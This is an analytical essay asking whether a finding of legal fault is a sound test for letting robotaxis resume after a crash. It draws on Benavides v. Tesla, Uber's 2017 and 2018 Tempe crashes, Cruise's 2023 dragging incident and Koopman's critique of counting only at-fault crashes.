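# Legal fault as the test for resuming deployment of autonomous systems

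## What do fault, avoidability and safety each mean after an accident?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions. Companies use such systems to run robotaxis in a growing number of cities. After a serious accident, the company often takes its cars off the road, by choice or on a regulator's order, and someone then has to decide when they may return. One approach is to let them return once the police, a court or the company itself has blamed somebody else. Whether that test is sound depends on how much we can learn about the system from a finding of blame. A hypothetical crash helps to distinguish fault, avoidability and safety.

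Suppose an automated car is doing 40 miles an hour on a dry road, with a green light and the right of way. An oncoming driver turns left across its lane, panics, and stops 40 meters ahead. The automated car needs about 23 meters to stop under hard braking, so it has just under a second to start braking. Its software takes a second and a half to recognize the stopped car as an obstacle. The automated car hits it at about 26 miles an hour, and a passenger in the other car breaks a hip.

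There are at least four separate questions to ask about this:

- Who broke a duty? The turning driver, who failed to yield.
- Who pays? Probably that driver's insurer, though part of the bill might fall on the company behind the automated car.
- Was the crash avoidable? Yes. Software that reacted about half a second sooner would have stopped the car short.
- Is the system fit to run again? That depends on whether the software will be as slow with the next obstacle, which could be a child.

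If the software had braked in time, the turning driver would still have broken the same rule, but nobody would have gone to hospital. So establishing that the driver breached a duty doesn't settle whether the software could have avoided the crash.

### Fault and liability in law

Fault here means a finding that a party broke a legal duty, such as a traffic rule or the duty to take reasonable care. A party is liable for negligence only if it failed to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show both the failure and that it caused the harm.

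Comparative fault means dividing blame among several parties by percentage. If a jury put 80% of the blame for the invented crash on the turning driver and 20% on the robotaxi company, in many states the company would owe the passenger 20% of the damages.

Strict liability makes a party liable for harm it caused, however much care it took. In the textbook case, a contractor whose blasting damages a neighbor's house pays for the damage even if the crew did everything right.

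American courts also use the word "strict" for the liability of companies that sell defective products, which can mislead because the product must still have a defect. The defect can be in its manufacture (one unit departs from the intended design), its warnings, or its design. Design matters most for an automated driving system, since a whole fleet may run the same software. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the two tests Florida recognizes for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that the product was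 not reasonably safe without it.

Most American courts favor the risk-utility test. Henderson and Twerski, in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, defend the alternative-design requirement as the majority rule. They are not neutral, because they were reporters for the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the summary of American law that contains the requirement. Another commentary, *Restatement Third, Torts*, connects the risk-utility test with negligence. The requirement is not universal, since Pennsylvania's high court declined to adopt this Restatement. But in most places, a "strict" liability suit over a design depends on much the same comparison as a negligence suit, between what the company built and what it could reasonably have built. The injured passenger in the invented crash would probably need an expert to show that a feasible system could have recognized the obstacle in under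 a second.

That is close to asking whether the harm was avoidable. Avoidable harm is harm that a stated reference driver or a feasible design would have prevented, whoever was legally at fault. A reference driver is a model or description of a human driver used as the standard of comparison. The legal inquiry is narrower in two ways. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) points out that Florida courts must judge a product by the state of the art when the company made it. And a manufacturer need not choose the safest possible design, only one that is not unreasonably dangerous. Both limits are sensible for deciding whether a company should pay damages over a car it sold years ago, but they are much less relevant to whether its current software should be deployed.

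### Who decides, and how long it takes

Different bodies take up these questions, with different evidence and at very different speeds. The times in the table are rough.

| Body | What it decides | Main evidence | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Whether someone broke a traffic law | Statements, the scene, sometimes vehicle data | Hours to weeks |
| Insurers | Who pays a claim | Police report, photographs, vehicle data | Weeks to months |
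| Courts | Who is liable, and for what share | Sworn testimony, experts, company records | Years |
| Safety regulators | Whether a vehicle or fleet poses an unacceptable risk | Crash reports, company data, patterns across many crashes | Days for an urgent order, years for a full inquiry |
| No-blame investigators | Why the crash happened and what would prevent another | Technical examination, vehicle data, interviews | A year or more |

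A police citation carries weight in a later claim. Nolo's *Who Is Liable in a Self-Driving Car Crash?*, a legal guide for the public, gives the example of a side-impact crash in which the other driver gets a ticket for running a red light, and says the ticket will almost certainly show who caused the crash. When a driverless car is involved, this evidence can be one-sided. Texas and Arizona allow police to cite the owner of an automated driving system, but California police had no way to cite a car without a driver. A California law creating "notices of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" was due to take effect only in the summer of 2026. Before then, a ticket for the human driver and none for the robotaxi showed very little about the robotaxi, because police could not have ticketed it.

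Payment is also a poor guide to fault. In a few states with no-fault insurance, injured drivers claim first on their own policies. A company can also promise in advance to pay. *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, in the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, reports that the robotaxi operator Waymo accepts liability for the operation of its driving system in every market it enters. Waymo can pay under that policy without admitting that its software drove badly.

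Regulators can examine many crashes together without finding anyone legally at fault in any of them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, requires companies to report most crashes of automated vehicles within five days, while states mostly regulate how and where the vehicles operate. Nolo describes NHTSA's review of 956 reported crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The agency concluded that a "critical safety gap" had contributed to at least 467 collisions. A human was supposed to be supervising every one of those cars, so an inquiry limited to the driver's duty would have missed the pattern.

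A no-blame investigation looks for causes and remedies without assigning legal responsibility. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates major transport accidents this way and issues recommendations that it cannot enforce. In 2017 the board recommended that Tesla and other carmakers add safeguards to confine automated controls to the conditions they were designed for. Two years later a Tesla on Autopilot killed someone on a road outside those conditions, and the victims' lawyers quoted the recommendation in court.

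### Shared blame in *Benavides v. Tesla*

That case involved driver assistance, not a driverless car. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the human must watch the road throughout and is legally the driver. On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S toward a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph limit and took the car to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which hit the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and Dillon Angulo suffered severe injuries.

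There was little doubt that McGee had broken a traffic rule. The Irish Times' *‘It happened so fast’* describes a body-camera recording in which he admitted to an officer at the scene that he had run the stop sign. The Miami Herald reported that he later pleaded no contest to careless driving. An operator waiting to learn whether someone else was at fault would have known before morning.

The evidence about the car took much longer to come out, and some of it helped Tesla. In 2021 it was still unclear from the police data whether McGee or Autopilot had raised the speed; by 2025 both sides accepted that it was McGee. Both also agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. But the order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida also records that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe.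 It gave no audible warning of them and never applied its emergency brakes. (The parties disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled those brakes.)

In three months of ownership, McGee had accumulated 23 "strikeouts", the penalty for repeated inattention, which turned Autopilot off for the rest of the drive. He often got it back by pulling over, shifting into Park and then back into Drive, which took two and a half minutes on average. One of the plaintiffs' experts argued that a one-week lockout would have kept Autopilot off that night or made McGee more careful. Tesla did not concede either point, and the judge was persuaded by its objection that a longer lockout would have changed the timing of every later strikeout. She still let the jury hear the theory, and noted that Tesla had since adopted a week-long lockout.

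Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. The judge rejected this at summary judgment in June 2025, because Florida law allows an injury to have several legal causes if each contributed substantially. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

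Tesla's share of the damages was larger than its share of the blame. The jury set compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the Expert Institute's breakdown, and Tesla's 33% of that total is $42.57 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which Tesla bears alone because Florida law did not divide them among the parties. McGee had settled separately and was not a defendant. Tesla therefore faces a bill of about $243 million, after refusing an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

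Tesla's liability also depended on who was hurt. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were Tesla drivers, and the Marquette University Law School post notes that in most states a driver with 67% of the fault would have collected nothing. Tesla would have owed that driver nothing even if the car had the same defects and behaved identically.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce brief argues that the jury was wrong. It lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot in places like Card Sound Road, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. It replies that no 2019 car would have prevented the crash, that ordinary buyers expected none of these features, and that braking for objects outside the lane would cause false stops and rear-end collisions. The last point is serious, because a design that prevents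 one crash and causes two others is no improvement. But it does not apply to the location block, which the plaintiffs said General Motors already used, or to the longer lockout.

Judge Beth Bloom denied Tesla's post-trial motions in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict, according to Carrier Management (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, so the division of blame was not final more than seven years after the crash.

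The jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to McGee, the driver. A robotaxi has no driver, so the jury's percentages are a weak guide to what would happen after a driverless crash. Two other lessons from the case apply better to robotaxis. Blame can be shared, and an early, correct finding against one person can leave a design problem unaddressed.

### Two forms of the rule

A return condition is what must be true, and what someone must show, before a suspended system may operate again. The rule that makes fault the return condition comes in two forms:

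- Weak form: a finding that someone else was at fault is one reason to resume, to weigh alongside everything else known about the system.
- Strong form: such a finding is sufficient. Once it exists, the operator may resume without showing anything further about how the system behaved or will behave.

The weak form is hard to reject outright, because if the automated car had the right of way, it did not run the light, and that rules out one worrying explanation of the crash. The strong form is inexpensive and often quick to apply. It relies on traffic rules that the operator did not write, and it does not keep a useful service off the road because of someone else's bad driving. But its supporters must accept the fairly bold claim that no crash that was entirely another person's fault can ever justify a longer suspension, however badly the system reacted.

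Anyone applying the strong form has to settle how much of the blame must lie elsewhere and who decides. In *Benavides*, Tesla would have passed a rule that others must bear most of the blame. If others had to bear all of it, Tesla would have passed in 2019 on the basis of McGee's confession but failed in 2025 on the basis of the jury's verdict. The operator's own review is faster than a court, but the operator has an interest in the result and usually holds the data. Electrek reports that the *Benavides* judge sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. An operator that wants its cars back on the road within days will usually have to rely on the police account and its own, without a court's finding.

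## What happened when Uber and Cruise kept driving after blame fell on another driver?

Uber put its self-driving cars back on the road three days after a crash in March 2017, relying on a police account and a quick review of its own. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. Cruise kept its fleet running while it told the press about the other driver. In March 2018, a year after Uber resumed driving, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in the same city as the 2017 crash. The federal investigation of that death examined the company and its software in unusual detail.

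### Tempe, March 2017

On March 24, 2017, an Uber Volvo XC90 was driving itself south on McClintock Drive in Tempe, Arizona, with two Uber employees in front and no passengers. It was in the rightmost of three lanes, and traffic had backed up in the other two. The Volvo entered an intersection at 38 mph in a 40 mph zone as the light turned yellow. A Honda CR-V coming the other way turned left across the two backed-up lanes and hit the Volvo's left side. The Volvo struck a signal pole and two more cars and came to rest on its right side. Nobody was seriously hurt.

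The queue had hidden each car from the other's driver. *Uber Safety Driver*, a press article reposted by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, quotes both drivers' statements to the police. The Honda's driver thought the third lane was clear until she saw a car "flying through the intersection". Uber's safety driver, whose job was to take over if the software failed, wrote that there was "no time to react".

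Police cited the Honda's driver for failing to yield and said the Uber was not at fault. They were probably right, because a driver turning left has to yield to oncoming traffic and the Uber had entered the intersection while the light was still yellow.

Uber had suspended testing in Tempe, Pittsburgh and San Francisco after the crash. It resumed first in San Francisco, on the morning of Monday, March 27, while it was still investigating. According to Fortune's *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Back on the Streets of San Francisco* (2017), a spokeswoman said the company felt confident because its cars there carried no passengers. That is an odd reason, since the lack of passengers doesn't protect people in other cars or on foot. Later that day, before the full police report was out, Uber also cleared its cars in Tempe and Pittsburgh, having "wrapped up a brief investigation", according to the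 Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Uber resumes self-driving program three days after Arizona crash* (2017).

The police report came out on March 29 and was more complicated than the summary. Insurance Journal's *Police Report on Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Tells Complex Tale* (2017) quoted one witness who blamed the Uber for "trying to beat the light and hitting the gas so hard". No other witness in the report blamed the Uber, and the police didn't change their view. According to Business Insider's *Police*, Uber said the car had held a steady 38 mph.

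The witness may well have been wrong that the car sped up. But Uber's reply also disclosed that its cars always went through a yellow light at their current speed if they had time to clear the intersection. One human driver might have that habit, but Uber's whole test fleet could be expected to do the same thing, even when a queue of cars blocked the view.

### What a review would have had to answer

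The citation settled who should have yielded. To judge whether the cars were ready to return, engineers would have needed the Volvo's own logs, and answers to questions like these:

- When did the sensors first pick up the Honda, and when did the software first predict that it would cross? The queue blocked the safety driver's view, but the car's sensors might have had a better one.
- Did the car brake or steer before the impact? If it didn't, was there really no time, or did the software fail to use the time it had?
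- Did the software treat a line of stopped traffic beside an open lane as a reason to slow down? At 38 mph a car needs about 21 meters to stop under hard braking. At 25 mph it needs about 9.
- Was the rule for yellow lights a sensible one where the car couldn't see who might be turning?
- Uber trained its safety drivers to take over at a yellow light if they felt uncomfortable. Could anyone have done that here in time?
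- How often had the cars come close to a crash like this one already?

Government Technology's *Uber's Arizona Accident Raises Questions on Autonomous Vehicle Safety* summarizes internal Uber figures that Recode obtained. In the week ending March 8, 2017, safety drivers took over about once every 0.8 miles. Most takeovers are harmless, but the cars averaged only about 200 miles between "critical" ones, where the car would otherwise have hit a person or done serious property damage. The fleet drove about 20,000 miles a week, which implies about 100 critical takeovers. Insurance Journal also cited a New York Times report that an Uber had run a red light in San Francisco the year before, and that the cars' mapping system had missed traffic lights on five other occasions.

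Very little is public about what Uber's review looked at. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Self-Driving Ubers Return to the Road Following Arizona Crash* (2017) says that Uber grounded the fleet to find the cause of the crash and assess whether the other cars were safe to return. Uber then put them back on the road without releasing any findings or announcing any changes. The police report doesn't describe how the software tried to avoid the Honda, and Uber wouldn't say whether it had given the police any sensor data or camera images. Arizona, unlike California, didn't require the company to file a crash report.

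Uber's review may have been adequate. A weekend is long enough to replay one log, and the engineers may have found that the Honda wasn't visible until half a second before the impact. They may also have found a problem and fixed it without announcing it. Uber never said publicly that it was resuming because the police had cleared it, so this case doesn't prove that fault was the only condition for resuming. But people outside the company had only the police finding and Uber's word as evidence.

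### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, another self-driving Uber Volvo struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe. One safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel.

The early accounts again pointed away from Uber. Streetsblog's *Video of the Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Upends the Victim-Blaming Narrative* (2018) complained that the police had described Herzberg as stepping "out of the shadows" and had stressed that she was not in a crosswalk. Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, called her own analysis preliminary, and it didn't hold up for long. IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* worked out that Herzberg had covered about 42 feet of road, which at a normal walking pace takes more than ten seconds. Four nights after the crash, police drove the same Volvo toward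 an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle at the same spot. The driver could see her from 637 feet away. (The car was doing only 5 mph, and the driver presumably knew what to look for.)

Still, the first account was accurate. Herzberg had broken Arizona law by crossing there and failing to yield, and tests found enough methamphetamine in her blood to impair her judgment. A finding of fault against her would have been correct, but it would have left out almost everything federal investigators later found.

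The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software registered, moment by moment:

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None, at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, at times unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane | Slight slowing for a planned right turn |
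| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Emergency recognized, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alarm sounds, gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Vasquez takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

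The sensors worked, detecting Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record it could not determine her direction of travel, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane like a car, even though she was walking steadily across the road. The software also did not account for jaywalking, because it never assigned the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

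That explains the first four seconds, and two design choices explain the last one. If avoiding a collision needed very hard braking (above 7 meters per second squared, or with a sharper onset than a set limit), the software waited one second before acting. Uber had added the delay because it worried about false alarms, and it expected the safety driver to step in meanwhile, but the software didn't alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, even if braking hard would have reduced the speed of impact.

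A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking as hard as the software allowed, starting 1.2 seconds before the crash, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 to 24 mph, depending on how quickly the brakes took hold.

The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars interfered with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with the factory system on. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its model assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British test center, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed a great deal.

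### Probable cause, and 37 earlier incidents

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. A probable cause is not a finding of fault. Vasquez was streaming a television show and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

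The board listed three of Uber's failings as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its safety drivers, and inadequate safeguards against "automation complacency", the well-studied tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

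Uber had a camera pointed at Vasquez's face, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the footage before her crash. The company had no safety division. The car that the Honda hit in March 2017 had two people in it, and Uber resumed driving after that crash without committing to keep two people in each car. That autumn, it cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars.

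According to the report, Uber's cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the fatal crash. In 33 of them (89%), another vehicle struck the Uber, 25 times from behind and 8 times in a sideswipe. In two more, a passing pedestrian vandalized a stopped car. In the remaining two, the Uber clipped a bent post that stuck out into its lane, and the safety driver swerved away from an oncoming car and hit a parked one.

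Anyone judging Uber's program by fault would have counted only one incident in eighteen months, involving a bent post. That count did not show how the cars handled people crossing in the middle of a block, although they had driven that route about 50,000 times and Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The drivers presumably braked for them, and crash figures leave out dangers that a human averts in time.

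Other warnings came from Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's testing division, who emailed the company's executives and lawyers shortly before Herzberg's death. Fortune (2018) quotes Miller as writing that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", usually because of the safety driver or the technology. According to Smart Cities Dive, Miller also complained that Uber had not promptly investigated several accidents. In one of them, a car had driven along a sidewalk. Miller remarked, according to Gizmodo, that Waymo, Miller's previous employer, might have grounded its whole fleet for weeks over that incident.

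Miller's numbers are hard to reconcile with the NTSB's. Damage every other day would mean about 14 incidents in February alone, but the NTSB's total is 37 in a year and a half. Miller may have been counting scrapes under manual control, or damage missing from the records the investigators saw. Either way, Miller was looking at what the cars and the people in them were doing wrong, which gave a much worse picture than the list of who hit whom.

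### Uber's second return

This time Uber stayed off public roads for nine months. It stopped testing everywhere the day after the crash. A week later Arizona's governor suspended its right to test in the state, and in May Uber said it would not go back there whatever the investigation found.

Pittsburgh was the obvious place for Uber to restart, since its engineers worked there. The mayor, William Peduto, wanted Uber to wait until the federal investigation was finished and to limit its cars to 25 mph, so that anyone they hit would be more likely to live, according to Fortune's *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash* (2018). Uber resumed on December 20, 2018, eleven months before the NTSB adopted its report, but it kept the cars to a maximum of 25 mph on a one-mile loop near its offices.

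By then it had changed a great deal, according to the NTSB:

- The software kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- The one-second delay was gone, and the car braked hard even if it could only soften the impact.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber changed the frequency of its own radars so that the two systems could run together.
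- Each car carried two employees again. A camera sounded a chime if the one at the wheel looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.
- Uber set up a separate safety department, and any employee could ask for testing to stop.

Uber reran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software. The software recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it, and missed her. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because Uber had written the fixes with this crash in mind and ran the test itself. The company also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it had only checked at speeds up to 25 mph. It expected to need four to five years to fully put in place its new system for managing safety. Given these limitations, the tiny loop and low speed make more sense,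 since they limited the harm if the repairs turned out to be incomplete.

The Yavapai County Attorney took over the criminal case from Maricopa County because of a possible conflict of interest, and in March 2019 found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

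Prosecutors can reasonably clear a company whose software needs rewriting, because they have to ask whether they could prove a crime, and bad engineering often isn't one. But that clearance would not have been a good reason to resume testing. If Uber had kept its cars parked until the prosecutors decided, and then sent them out unchanged, it would have waited almost a year and the cars would still have discarded their record of where a pedestrian had been each time they reclassified her. Uber actually made the repairs and resumed testing before the prosecutors announced a decision.

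### Did the quick return in 2017 lead to the death in 2018?

Nobody has shown that Uber's return to the road after the March 2017 crash led to the fatal crash in 2018, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The first crash involved a Honda hidden behind a queue of cars, while the second involved a pedestrian who was in plain view of the sensors for more than five seconds. Uber also kept changing its software, and it isn't publicly known whether the March 2017 version had the same faults. Even a thorough review of the Honda crash might not have examined the code that predicted where pedestrians would go.

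There is also selection bias here. Uber's weekend review in 2017 gets attention because someone died a year later. Other companies have surely paused after a crash that wasn't their fault, resumed driving within days, and had no serious crash afterward.

The police finding of March 2017 was correct, but it didn't reveal the weaknesses that mattered in March 2018, because those lay in the software and in how Uber ran its tests. A review of the cars' behavior might have found them, though how likely that was is unknown. For example, an engineer asking why the Volvo did or didn't brake for the Honda would have had to look at the rules for emergency braking, and would have found the one-second delay if it was already there.

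### Cruise, October 2, 2023

The crash was much more closely linked to the decision to keep driving in Cruise's case than in Uber's, because the Cruise car behaved dangerously during the crash, seconds after the other driver's part in it was over.

By the autumn of 2023, Cruise was charging for rides in San Francisco in cars with no human driver. Its relations with the city were poor. Its cars had blocked traffic and obstructed emergency crews, and in August, after one collided with a fire truck, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had asked Cruise to cut its fleet. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs what happened next from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote one on how the company dealt with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a technical one.

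At about 9:29 p.m. a Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a green light. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal. Times here run from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

- 7.9 seconds before: she steps into the crosswalk. The Cruise car predicts that she will be out of its lane in time and keeps accelerating toward her, from about 5 mph to 13 mph.
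- 4.7 seconds before: she has cleared the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic blocks her way and she stops in front of the Nissan.
- 2.9 seconds before: the Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking. The Cruise car's camera records it.
- 0.8 seconds before: the impact has thrown her into the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead. Exponent calculated that braking at this moment would have avoided her altogether. The car speeds up slightly.
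- 0.25 seconds before: the car commands braking and steering.
- Impact: the car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel runs over her.
- 1.8 seconds after: the car comes to a stop. About a twentieth of a second later it sets off again.
- 8.8 seconds after: it stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The car moved the second time because its software was designed to pull over after a crash, so as not to block the road. But the software had classified the collision as a side impact and did not recognize that a person was underneath. The car stopped only because a wheel was slipping against her body. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

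The Nissan's driver, who fled, was clearly mainly to blame. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers correctly wrote that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan, but its driver had no part in the Cruise car's decision to start moving again with a woman underneath. Exponent conceded that an attentive human would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Koopman adds that Cruise may have been partly at fault even in a strict legal sense, because California requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take care and reduce speed, and the Cruise car sped up. But it did so in the earlier seconds, when the pedestrian was crossing in front of it, and a court might not have found that this caused any harm.

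### What Cruise told people

Cruise's contractors in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, while it was still dragging the woman. They could see and hear what had happened. As far as the reports show, nobody at Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, but a bystander did. The company first logged the crash as a minor collision. By 3:45 the next morning, someone had written in its crisis channel that the car had moved forward with her beneath it.

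By the time Cruise was briefing officials and the press on October 3, more than 100 of its people knew, including the chief executive. What they passed on varied with the audience:

- Reporters saw a video that ended at the moment of impact. Cruise's leaders thought they had no duty to tell the press the rest.
- San Francisco officials saw the whole video and discussed the dragging.
- The DMV said that Cruise never told it about the dragging, and that it found out from another government agency. Cruise's staff had tried to show the video over a bad internet connection, and didn't bring the dragging up in conversation.
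- NHTSA was said to have received the full video, but Cruise didn't show all of it in their meeting. Two written reports to the agency, due one day and ten days after the crash, left the dragging out.

Cruise's managers at first felt that the press was treating them unfairly, with some reason, since some early coverage mentioned a woman pinned under a robotaxi but left out the Nissan. They set about correcting the coverage. "Another driver hit her first" fully answered the question of who started the crash, but it gave them very little reason to ask anything further. According to Koopman, the chief executive justified keeping the cars on the road by calling the crash an "extremely rare event" and pointing to the fleet's overall record.

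That would be a fair defense of the first impact, because pedestrians are rarely thrown into a car's path from the next lane. But it is a poor defense of the dragging, because the software could also misread other collisions and pull over, whoever caused them. The cars kept driving in San Francisco with that software for three more weeks.

### Suspension, return and closure

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. It gave three grounds: the vehicles were not safe for public operation, the company had misrepresented information about their safety, and its testing posed an unreasonable risk to the public. None of these depends on who was at fault for the collision. The second doesn't concern the driving, so the case is hard to use as evidence about safety tests alone. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose, more than the crash, was arguably the main reason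 operations had to stop. If Cruise had been more open, it might have kept its permits, perhaps with a smaller fleet and new software.

On November 2, Cruise reported the dragging to NHTSA in writing and recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responds after a collision. The company could have made the same change in the first week if it had asked then what its own car did wrong.

The Quinn Emanuel report, published in January 2024, blamed Cruise's failures on poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a misunderstanding of the company's obligations to the government and the public. It called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". Eleven employees involved in briefing officials left, including the chief executive, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. But safety engineering was outside the scope of both reports,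 and Quinn Emanuel interviewed nobody at the DMV. Koopman suggests reading the reports as the most favorable account Cruise could give while trying to win back trust. That makes their admissions about the late braking and the dragging more believable, but it also makes it harder to know what to conclude from anything they leave out.

Cruise returned slowly. It sent out human-driven cars in Phoenix in April 2024 and began self-driving tests there with a safety driver in May. It then expanded to Dallas and Houston, and in the autumn it brought a few supervised cars back to the San Francisco Bay Area. The suspension had never covered its permit for testing with a safety driver. Having a safety driver also addressed the failure of October 2, since anyone in the driver's seat would have known not to pull away.

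Cruise never resumed driverless passenger service. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. It cited the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market.

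## Can a system that is never at fault still be unsafe?

A system can avoid all blame for crashes and still be unsafe. Uber and Cruise each pointed to another driver after a single crash, and supporters of robotaxis often do the same for whole fleets by counting only the crashes that the robotaxis caused. By that count, a car that other drivers keep hitting has a perfect record. Crash data are needed to tell whether any real fleet is like that. The data on Waymo, the only operator that publishes detailed mileage, suggest that its fleet isn't.

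### Koopman's case against counting only at-fault crashes

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued against the at-fault count. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, he describes how a robotaxi might brake unexpectedly, or much harder than a person would, and be hit by drivers behind it who expect it to drive like a human. Those drivers usually get the blame, so the robotaxi's at-fault count stays at zero even if it has twice as many crashes as a human driver and its passengers get hurt.

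The at-fault count also doesn't measure defensive driving. Most road conflicts have an initiator, whose action creates the conflict, and a responder, who must react to it. A good responder prevents crashes that would have been someone else's fault. If two robotaxis are never at fault, they have the same at-fault count even if one stops for nearly everyone who runs a red light and the other hits them all. Koopman expects companies to improve what they measure, so a company that publishes only at-fault crashes has less reason to improve how its cars respond to conflicts that others create.

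Koopman's other objections are about how anyone decides who was at fault:

- While a case is in the courts, the company can tell the public that it wasn't to blame.
- A company that settles a lawsuit usually admits nothing, so the question of blame stays open for good.
- A pedestrian with moderate injuries may not find a lawyer willing to take on a robotaxi company over a small sum.
- The company writes its own crash reports. In one case, two robotaxis hit the same vehicle as a truck towed it along. The company blamed the way the truck was towing it, and later recalled its software to fix the problem.
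- Blame can hide a bad decision. One robotaxi turned left in front of an oncoming car that was speeding, and the crash injured a person in each vehicle. The company put most of the fault on the other driver, but it was still a bad turn.

Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, borrows a distinction from sports between forced errors, which are crashes that the car couldn't reasonably have avoided, and unforced errors, which are crashes that it could have. If another driver runs a red light, and the robotaxi detects this in time to stop but drives on, the resulting crash is an unforced error by the robotaxi.

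Koopman would keep an at-fault count as a second measure, provided someone independent assigned the blame. A fleet shouldn't drive negligently even if total harm falls. Comparing the two counts would also show whether robotaxis were preventing crashes or just shifting the blame for them to human drivers.

### A fleet with half the blame and twice the crashes

Suppose that an average human driver in some city is in four crashes per million miles and causes two of them. A robotaxi there is in eight and causes one. Over 10 million miles, the totals are:

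| | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes they caused | 20 | 10 |
| Crashes someone else caused | 20 | 70 |
| All crashes | 40 | 80 |

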